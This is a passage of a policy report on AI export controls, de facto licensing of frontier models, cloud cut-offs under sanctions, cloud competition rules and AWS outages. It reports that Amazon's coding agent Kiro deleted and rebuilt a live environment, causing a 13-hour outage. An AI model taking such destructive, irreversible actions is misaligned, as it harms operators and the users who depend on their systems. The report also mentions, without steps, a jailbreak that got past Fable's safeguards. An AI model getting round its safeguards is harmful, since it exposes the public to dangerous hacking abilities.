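David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail badly enough to let people use a "cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

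The concern had some basis, because Fable and Mythos are the same model. Only the safeguards separated the public from a system that Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who saw a small gap in the safeguards three days after release could reasonably worry about a larger one.

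But the gap that Amazon found seems to have given attackers very little. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, withdrawing Fable took nothing in the Amazon report away from hackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, but it named the models, whereas the government has not published the evidence that officials considered proof.

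The order was also a poor fit for the problem. It did not forbid Americans to use Fable, although an American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and a foreign spy could borrow an American's account. Fixing the safeguards dealt with the weakness whatever the user's nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This objection holds for a model people can download, but Fable ran on servers Anthropic controlled, and the company disabled it within hours.

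Some critics suspected that the June order was revenge. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That case concerned the Pentagon's own measures, so it does not establish why the Commerce Department acted. The limits on OpenAI's next model, two weeks after the order, suggest that hostility to Anthropic was not the only motive.

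In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It mainly objected to the standard that Commerce seemed to apply. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

### What foreign customers lost, and what they could use instead

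Targeted American sanctions had already cut off some organisations abroad from their cloud services, but the June order covered customers in allied countries who had done nothing wrong. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from the loss. At a G7 summit lunch in France that month, attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn ...", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

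The immediate damage to most customers was limited, because Fable was only three days old and the systems they had used the week before still worked. They had three main alternatives.

| Option in June 2026 | Cost in capability | Remaining risk of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8 | Loss of Fable's improvements | Anthropic or the US government could withdraw it too |
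| A second American supplier, such as OpenAI with GPT-5.5 | Also weaker than Fable overall | The US government could send OpenAI a similar letter |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own machines, such as the Chinese GLM-5.2 | About six months behind leading American models | None for the copy already downloaded |

The figure for GLM-5.2 comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, according to National Law Review, judged the model comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6. The gap varies by task and may not matter for ordinary office work. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. But customers who used Mythos to search their networks for unknown flaws had no equal substitute, since Anthropic rated it above every other model for that work.

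Switching models also takes effort. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that calls the blocked model, then check the replacement against their contracts, data rules and testing procedures. A customer running an open-weight model needs suitable chips and people to maintain them. Chinese models can create their own legal risks for businesses subject to American export law.

Third countries offered no easy substitute either. National Law Review describes France's Mistral as the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently place near the frontier, but says its best model still falls short of it. Many national AI projects build on American or Chinese models. A bank in São Paulo could therefore protect itself best by keeping a tested open-weight model ready for essential work and renting the strongest American model for the rest.

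### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody can read

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary programme for examining advanced models before release. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the security agencies would build a classified test of hacking ability, and developers could ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold. Participating developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release, compared with 90 days in an earlier draft. Lawfare reported that some critics of the earlier draft feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

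The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 26 June, however, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general launch, and Sam Altman called the change, which the government had requested, "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

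Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen who received early access to their most powerful models. By mid-July the administration was making that choice, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. But two weeks earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire.

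The administration finished the framework in August but kept it secret, and had still not published the text by 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licence is permission that someone must get before acting, or face a penalty. Formally, no American developer needs one to release a model. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by executive order alone, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt that had no basis in statute.

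In practice, the government asked OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI held the broad launch until it had approval. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only". The centre often criticises Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

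"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated these two companies in the summer of 2026, but it is less certain that this is a settled system. The evidence is one compulsory order and several requests, and nobody knows what would happen if a developer refused a request about a model with modest hacking ability. The arrangement also lacks features that make a licence tolerable for the company that needs it, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

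The government can publish its rules for reviewing models without revealing how it tests them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, but notes that export rules on encryption long specified key lengths publicly while the government kept its methods classified. With a published threshold for hacking ability, developers would likewise know when to expect a review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and give the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override.

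Foreign governments would still depend on American decisions under either proposal. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, until American agencies had examined them. A US official justified this partly by saying "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organisations. Britain had no legal claim to either model, because the institute's access depended on voluntary agreements with the developers.

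## Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

In 2025, a year before the American order on Anthropic's models, two users lost access to Microsoft's services after governments imposed sanctions on them: Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The ICC, based in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* noted that Khan's case in particular fed European fears that Washington has a "kill switch" for the continent's computing.

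### The prosecutor's email

President Trump signed a sanctions order against the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 6 February 2025, after its judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The order named only one person, the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. On 15 May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The story relied on ICC staff. Spokespeople for Khan and the court declined to comment, and Microsoft did not reply.

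Microsoft later disputed part of this in a statement to Danish media. It acknowledged the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but added, "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." Both statements can be true because the court was the customer and Khan was one of its users.

The sanction clearly led to Khan losing his email account, but the public evidence does not settle who gave the instruction. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites a report in which Microsoft said the court had moved Khan to Proton. Microsoft also told a British parliamentary committee that ending his access was the ICC's decision, then apologised and asked for the record to be corrected, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. In its corrected evidence, Microsoft says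 only that it was in contact with the court throughout.

On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source office software from a company owned by the German state. That left much of its American technology in place. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes a five-year, $2.5 million contract from 2022 with Relativity, a Chicago company whose cloud software the prosecutors use to review evidence. The court was still using Microsoft products in 2026.

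On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that the Treasury issued four general licences, which are standing permissions for dealings the sanctions would otherwise forbid. One lets most existing business continue until 7 April 2027. Another, General License 14, permits internet services, enterprise software, data storage and related cloud services with no stated end date. It is unclear whether software for reviewing evidence qualifies. Neither licence covers people sanctioned individually, so Microsoft may provide services to the court but not to a sanctioned judge who works there.

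Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* reported in September that the company had already stopped working with the court. The report's only source is a defence lawyer quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS, so the evidence is too weak to rely on.

### Nayara and the Delhi High Court

The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the suspension to Monday 28 July, but other reports do not make the exact day clear.

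Nayara's employees lost access to Outlook email, Teams and the data they kept in Microsoft's cloud. The company complained that it had paid for its licences in full. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions* reports that Nayara received no warning. The company turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for communications in the interim.

Nayara also filed a petition under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets courts order temporary protection while a contract dispute goes to arbitration. According to WorldECR (2025), the court issued notice on the Monday, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. The court closed the case, leaving Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara described this as a decision in its favour, but once the services were back, the court did not need to decide whether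 EU sanctions had justified the suspension.

### How a sanction reaches a cloud service

The American order binds "United States persons". The *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, define the term to include American companies' foreign branches, subsidiaries and employees, so Microsoft could not have avoided the order by serving Khan from a Dutch data centre through an Irish subsidiary. The order forbids providing funds, goods or services to a listed person or for that person's benefit, even under an existing contract. Khan's email account easily fits that description, even though the court was paying for it.

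In Nayara's case, the sanctions were European and the provider was American. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU, EU nationals anywhere, and foreign companies for any business they do at least partly in the EU. Microsoft has European subsidiaries, staff and data centres, any of which might have been involved in serving Nayara, but it has not publicly explained which link it thought applied. It also has a large European business to protect. A government can therefore put pressure on a foreign cloud provider that cannot give up doing business in its market. India had similar leverage through its courts.

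The scope of the EU's ban is also less clear. For a listed company, the ban usually covers "funds or economic resources". These include intangible assets, and so may include a software licence, but the ban does not mention services as such. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reported that Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the rules. Microsoft quickly restored the service while the sanctions were still in force, which suggests that the law had not clearly required a complete cut-off. But Microsoft was also talking to the EU, and may have received reassurance or decided to accept some legal risk.

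Companies have good reason to do more than the law requires. A wilful breach of the American sanctions rules can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, while closing one account costs a provider almost nothing. American and EU law also protect companies from many claims over sanctions they applied in good faith. Quell found that staff at one American human rights group had stopped answering emails from ICC officials, though Khan was then the only official on the sanctions list.

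Companies outside the United States also overcomply, because they fear losing access to American banks or being sanctioned themselves. Nicolas Guillou, a French ICC judge sanctioned in August 2025, lost the use of his Visa card and of services such as Airbnb. IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026) reports his observation that one American link in a chain of services can block the whole chain.

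The customer has no right to advance notice under the American order. The order's stated reason is that a listed person could move money instantly, which justifies freezing a bank account without notice better than it justifies closing an email account. The Treasury can choose to allow time. OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025) gave those dealing with people sanctioned on 5 June 2025 until 8 July to wind down those dealings.

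A listed person can ask the Treasury to reconsider, or sue the US government. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the court who was not himself listed, won temporary protection from prosecution for continuing his work, but the ruling covered only him. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch and three other human rights organisations sued to have the whole sanctions regime struck down, according to its report *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). Nayara could have challenged its listing before the EU's courts, but such cases usually take a year or more, and suing Microsoft in India was much faster.

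### What the two customers lost

| | Karim Khan | Nayara Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Services lost | His work email account | Email, Teams and access to data in Microsoft's cloud, across the company |
| Duration | No report that Microsoft restored it | Between two and twelve days |
| Immediate substitute | Proton Mail | Rediff, for communications only |
| Main legal route | The US Treasury or an American court | A contract claim against Microsoft in Delhi |

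Nayara's loss was shorter but far larger. Both customers could quickly send messages again because many companies sell email. Nayara's old messages and files were harder to replace because its new Rediff account did not restore them. A recent copy held outside Microsoft's cloud would have helped more than a second email provider. ICC staff reached a similar conclusion and began backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with the court.

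The suspension does not appear to have stopped Nayara's refinery. The company cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the EU imposed sanctions.

### Whether there is a kill switch

In the European debate, a "kill switch" means a US government order that would make American companies disable their services for European customers. David Newman, an American lawyer who spoke alongside a Microsoft executive in Dublin, denied that US law contains a "standing kill switch". Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk* reports that he acknowledged that the government can impose sanctions and export controls, but said it had used them overwhelmingly against adversaries and would face lawsuits if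 it cut off partners.

Even if the law contains no standing power to cut off services, a president can declare an emergency and impose sanctions on the same day, as Trump did with Khan. Such measures can affect allies as well as enemies. Most of America's closest allies belong to the court, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also affected customers in allied countries.

Still, the two cases are weak evidence that Washington could switch off cloud services for a whole economy. They show that a sanction on one named person or company can end the target's cloud services without warning. Cutting off a country would require thousands of such listings or a much broader ban, and American companies would lose the revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*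 (2026). Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, reads General License 14 as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's "digital sovereignty" movement. That reading is plausible, and it shows that commercial interests restrain Washington. But the Treasury has reserved the right to exclude anyone from its licences, so the court's access to cloud services still depends on American policy.

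Russia comes closest to an economy-wide cut-off. Microsoft announced that it would suspend new sales there soon after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but it was still cutting off existing corporate cloud customers in 2024. The Moscow Times (2024) also cites Russian media reports that Google had begun blocking its office apps for Russian companies under American sanctions, and reports that those apps hold about 30% of Russian companies' information. American providers can therefore withdraw from much of a large economy, but in Russia they did so in stages over about two years, during a major war.

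The term "kill switch" also draws attention away from other ways to lose a service. In August 2026 the United States sanctioned Autistici/Inventati, an Italian hosting collective that it accused of supporting violent far-left groups. The collective lost its PayPal account, its domain and its Italian bank account, and announced within days that it was closing. Being a European alternative to American providers did not protect it. A provider can also act without a government order. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after a review prompted by reporting in The Guardian.

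### What Microsoft and European governments have promised

Two weeks before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, including in court. If Microsoft lost, it would put "business continuity arrangements" in place (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*). The plan included keeping copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use.

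The promise would matter if the US government tried to shut down Microsoft's services across Europe, but it covers neither of the 2025 cases, because Khan was one sanctioned user and Nayara is in India. Microsoft discussed Khan with the ICC and the US government but announced no lawsuit on his behalf. Even where the promise applies, Microsoft would normally have to obey an order while challenging it, unless a judge suspended the order first. Partners would also need time to turn the stored code into a working service, and staff who could run and update it.

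European governments have mostly offered the court political support. After the October sanctions, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain said jointly that they "regret and strongly disagree" with the American decision, according to Radio Generation's *ICC vows to press ahead with war crimes cases despite US sanctions* (2026). The Dutch government, as the court's host, had already been asking service providers not to go further than the sanctions required, a modest request that could preserve services the law still allows.

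Belgium and Judge Guillou want the EU to use its Blocking Statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists. If the EU added the US sanctions on the ICC, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary could face penalties in Europe for closing a judge's account and in the United States for keeping it open. The EU tried this in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but many large European companies left Iran because they valued their American business more. The statute might still help a judge against a Dutch bank or a French hotel website that does little business in the United States and so has less to fear from US penalties.

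## The British cloud inquiry and the AWS outages

Few companies will ever be sanctioned, as Nayara was. A customer of an American cloud is more likely to lose service because of a technical fault, and will usually stay with the provider afterwards because moving is expensive. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years studying how customers get into this position. Its final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (31 July 2025), concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well.

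### Who sells cloud services

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The authority divides the market into infrastructure services, which rent out processing, storage and networking, and platform services, which add tools for building and running applications. It publishes market shares for 2024 as ranges, for Britain and the European Economic Area combined.

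| Provider | Infrastructure services | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5% too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but it did not find that prices were too high by that amount.

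AWS, Microsoft and Google hold roughly 70% of the European cloud market. European providers had 15% in July 2025, down from 29% in 2017, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Their revenue roughly tripled in that time, but the market grew about twice as fast. Newer figures in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change* put AWS at about 30% of the European market and Microsoft at 25%, so the three still have around 70% if Google's European share is close to its global one. Worldwide, AWS had 28% in the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to the Statista figures in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*.

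South Korea has large technology companies of its own, but AWS had 62% of its cloud market in 2021 and Microsoft 12%, according to the country's Fair Trade Commission. Naver, the biggest Korean provider, had 7%.

### Why fewer than 1% of customers switch each year

A high market share would matter less if customers could easily switch providers, but the CMA found that fewer than 1% switch in a year. Large customers often use a second cloud but still spend most of their money with one provider. The barriers to switching are known as lock-in, and the CMA found three main sources of it.

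Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds, while putting data in is usually free. The fees weigh most on small customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their spending.

Each cloud also has its own interfaces, permission system and versions of common tools, so an application written for one needs changes before it runs on another, and staff have to learn the new system. In *Technical barriers*, a working paper from the CMA's inquiry, one customer estimated that switching would take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees. Another said a 5% price rise would not make it switch. Many customers also thought the big three providers offered much the same thing, so they had little to gain from switching.

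AWS and Microsoft replied that the differences come from innovation. AWS argued that having to make new features compatible with everyone else's systems first would delay their release and reduce the reward for inventing them. This argument is reasonable for new services but less convincing for basic storage and networking, which all three companies have sold for many years.

Microsoft's software licences can give its cloud a price advantage that does not come from innovation. Many firms need Windows Server or Microsoft's database software wherever they run their applications. The CMA found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of these products than it charged some of its own cloud customers, and that customers mostly could not move existing licences to a rival cloud. A company that chose Microsoft's office and server software in the 1990s may therefore find Microsoft's cloud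 the cheapest today.

The authority decided that two other practices, discounts for committing to a level of spending and free credits for new customers, were not harming competition at the time.

### The cost of leaving for one firm

Suppose a British retailer spends $2 million a year with one provider, stores 1,000 terabytes there, and wants to move everything to a rival.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
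|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | 50 terabytes at $0.05 per gigabyte, the rest at $0.04 | $40,500 |
| Rewriting and testing software | Ten engineers for nine months, each costing $120,000 a year | $900,000 |
| Running both clouds during the move | Three months of double bills | $500,000 |
| Total | | $1,440,500 |

The data prices come from an illustration in the CMA's *Appendix M*, with the lower rate extended to all the remaining data. The other two rows are assumptions, and a firm with simpler software would pay much less. The CMA treats three years as a typical contract length. For the firm to recover the cost of moving within that time, the rival would have to be 24% cheaper, or just over 23% cheaper if the old provider waived the data fee.

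Hogg and Bulla (2026), of the Foundation for American Innovation, also argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that abolishing egress fees is harmless but does little for competition in the market as a whole. The retailer's case fits that argument, but a small minority of customers in the authority's data would have had to pay more than a tenth of their annual cloud spending to get their data out.

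Egress fees matter more to a firm that wants to use two clouds permanently. If the retailer copied a quarter of its data to a second provider each month, it would pay $10,500 each time at the same prices, or about 6% of its monthly bill. Over a year, these fees would add up to three times the one-off fee for leaving.

Amazon and Microsoft objected that the CMA's calculations used list prices, although many customers negotiate discounts, and that few firms move as much data between clouds as the calculations assumed. The CMA answered that firms may move so little because of the fees. It also conceded that its method leaves out some costs and some discounts, so a given customer's true figure could be higher or lower.

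AI may reduce the cost of switching cloud providers more than fee waivers do. If coding agents cut the retailer's engineering bill by two-thirds and it paid nothing to move its data, the rival would need to be only about 13% cheaper to justify the switch. The retailer would still have to run both systems until it trusted the new one.

### From voluntary changes to formal rules

The first big change to egress fees in Britain came from an EU law, the Data Act. It has limited what providers may charge for switching since January 2024, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. The CMA's *Appendix N* describes how the providers responded. Google announced free transfers for departing customers on the day the Act came into force, and AWS and Microsoft followed within about two months. All three made the offer worldwide, although the Act protects only customers in the EU. IBM planned not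 to offer British customers its cheaper rate.

The offers generally gave customers 60 days to finish moving, which is far too short for a move like the retailer's. AWS and Google based the credit on the data stored at the start, so a customer that had to copy some of it twice would probably pay for the second copy. The Data Act also gives customers contractual rights, including the right to start switching with no more than two months' notice.

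The British inquiry group had recommended that the authority consider giving both AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 its board chose a softer course. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies offered instead:

- British customers get 180 days of free transfers when they leave, even if they move only one service.
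- Customers who use several clouds pay no more than cost for moving data between them.
- AWS and Microsoft connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- Rivals and customers can formally ask for features that make the clouds work together.

The companies agreed to write the data-transfer terms into British contracts, so a customer could sue over a breach. The rest depends on the companies' cooperation, and they could face a formal investigation if they don't cooperate.

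The board had seen no real progress on Microsoft's licences and opened an investigation into its business software. In October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. It also said AWS and Microsoft had more to do on switching, and agreed with them to work next on how logins and permissions carry over between clouds.

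Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) called the cloud market intensely competitive and noted that Google, which had complained about Microsoft, was growing faster than Microsoft or Amazon. Google's growth is relevant evidence, but fast growth is easier from a small base, and the inquiry found that Google's share of infrastructure was at most a third of Microsoft's.

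The European Commission is taking the more formal route. In June it provisionally decided that AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission relied on their size, their long lead and the cost of switching away from them. It also called their AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in that choice but expected the role to grow.

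The final decision was still pending at the end of November. CNA reported that the Commission was set to confirm the designations within weeks and that the two services would have six months to comply with new obligations. AWS complained of overlapping rules. Brazil's competition authority is also investigating Microsoft's conduct in cloud computing, and Japan's is examining whether Azure makes it harder to combine services from different providers.

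### How a fault in Virginia reached British banks

On 20 October 2025 a fault in AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 14 and a half hours. Amazon's own incident report describes a chain of failures:

1. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Automated programs maintain the list of network addresses at which computers can find it. One program was running late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another program, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted it. Computers could no longer find the database, and an engineer had to repair the entry by hand.
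2. The database was back in just under three hours. In the meantime, the system that assigns physical servers to customers had lost track of many of them, because it stores its records in DynamoDB. When it tried to catch up, the backlog overwhelmed it, and customers could not start new virtual machines.
3. Newly started machines then had to wait for their network settings. The equipment that spreads traffic among machines tested them too early, judged some healthy ones to be faulty and took them out of service.

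The original fault was over by about 10.30 am in London, but the last effects continued until after 10 pm. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts, and the British tax authority's website had problems. The messaging service Signal, Snapchat and the game Roblox also failed. Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million user reports from over 60 countries, though one person can file several reports.

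AWS's London data centres did not suffer the fault. But some foreign companies used Virginia because it is AWS's oldest region and one of its largest, and others relied on a supplier that used it. Some AWS services elsewhere also needed Virginia to work. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not log in with certain credentials in any region for about an hour and a half, because the software checked user groups in Virginia. A British firm could therefore be unable to use its data even if it kept all of it in London.

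Such a failure can be harder to clean up when it interrupts an AI agent than when it takes down a website. If the outage had struck during the Osaka booking, the agent might have paid for the room, lost contact with the database that recorded the payment, and paid again after restarting. Designers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number that the bank will accept only once, but every company in the chain has to support it.

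### A coding agent's deletion and drone strikes in the Gulf

AWS had a much smaller outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported two months later, citing people at the company, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon disputed the emphasis, saying the cause was "user error" because an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. The outage affected one service that customers use to examine their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the outage. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

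Amazon is right that the incident was minor and that tighter permissions would have prevented it. But a human engineer with the same permissions would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix it. Broad permissions that were tolerable for careful people are riskier when an agent has them, and a cloud provider's agents work on systems that thousands of other companies rely on. There is no evidence that a coding agent contributed to the October outage.

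In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Amazon advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions.

AWS divides each region into several groups of data centres, far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. Its region in the Emirates has three groups, and the strikes disabled two. Customers who had paid to spread their systems across the region had prepared for independent accidents, but an enemy can attack several sites on the same day. The obvious remedy was to move the systems abroad, but firms whose regulators require data to stay in the country may not have been allowed to.

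### Supervising the suppliers of banks

Competition rules make it easier to leave a cloud provider. Financial regulators aim instead to keep banks working when a supplier fails. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and plan how they would leave a supplier of critical services.

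It also lets European regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The regulators can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It can decline a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service. Such an order would be hard to carry out, because a sudden suspension would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

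Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any supplier when the October outage hit Lloyds. Designation could have given regulators a reason to ask beforehand which services in London depended on systems in Virginia, a question few banks could answer. It would not have stopped the two programs in Virginia from interfering with each other.

### What a second cloud protects against

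Nine days after the AWS outage, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted Azure worldwide. The two failures had separate causes and did not overlap, so a firm that could run entirely on either cloud might have stayed online through both, while one that needed both clouds at once could have gone down twice.

If two cloud providers each fail for nine hours a year, or about 0.1% of the time, an application that needs both will be down for about 18 hours a year. An application that can run on either will be down for only about half a minute, provided the failures are independent and the switch is instant. A customer and cloud providers told the CMA that a second cloud can add a point of failure, as in the first case. Another customer had designed its application so that users would not immediately notice if either cloud stopped.

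Most firms cannot achieve the half-minute of downtime. The two copies of the application usually share something, such as a login service or a payment company, and if that fails for an hour a year, so does the application. Data also takes time to copy, so the second cloud may be missing the latest orders. If a large provider failed for days, many of its customers would try to rent machines from the same few rivals at once, and there might not be enough.

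Most firms with two clouds lack this protection because they run different work on each. Duplicating everything would cost the retailer much of a second $2 million bill, plus the fees for keeping the copies synchronized. It makes more sense to duplicate only essential functions, such as taking payments, and keep a tested backup of the rest outside the main provider.

A second American cloud also does not protect against American sanctions or export orders. A European provider would reduce that risk, but the CMA found that providers outside the big three offer a narrower range of services. The retailer would have to give up some of the tools its software uses or pay its engineers to rebuild them.

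## The European Union's rules for sovereign cloud services

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to limit foreign governments' power to read its data or interrupt it. American and European companies sell services under that name, but the EU has no common test for them. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act*, dated 3 June 2026, would create a test with four levels and require public bodies to buy services that pass it.

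### How American authorities can reach data in Europe

Under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it possesses or controls, wherever the server is. Criminal investigators still need a court's approval, and they need a warrant based on probable cause to read someone's emails. Surveillance law is less strict. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, intelligence agencies can collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each target.

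Customers in Europe have some legal protection. A provider can ask an American court to cancel an order that would make it break foreign law, but the CLOUD Act gives firm grounds for this only when the foreign country has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU has no such agreement in force. Under EU data protection law, a foreign court order alone is not enough to justify sending personal data abroad, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other. The US government has also promised to collect only what is necessary and proportionate in its surveillance, and has set up a court to review Europeans' complaints. Both safeguards come from a presidential order, which a later president could revoke.

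Encryption can protect data even if the law does not. If a hospital encrypts its archive and keeps the keys on its own premises, the cloud provider can hand over only unreadable files. But a cloud service usually has to decrypt data to search it, edit it or run an AI agent on it, so customer-held keys protect backups much better than they protect a working email system. Specialised chips can shield data during processing, though the customer then has to trust the chip maker.

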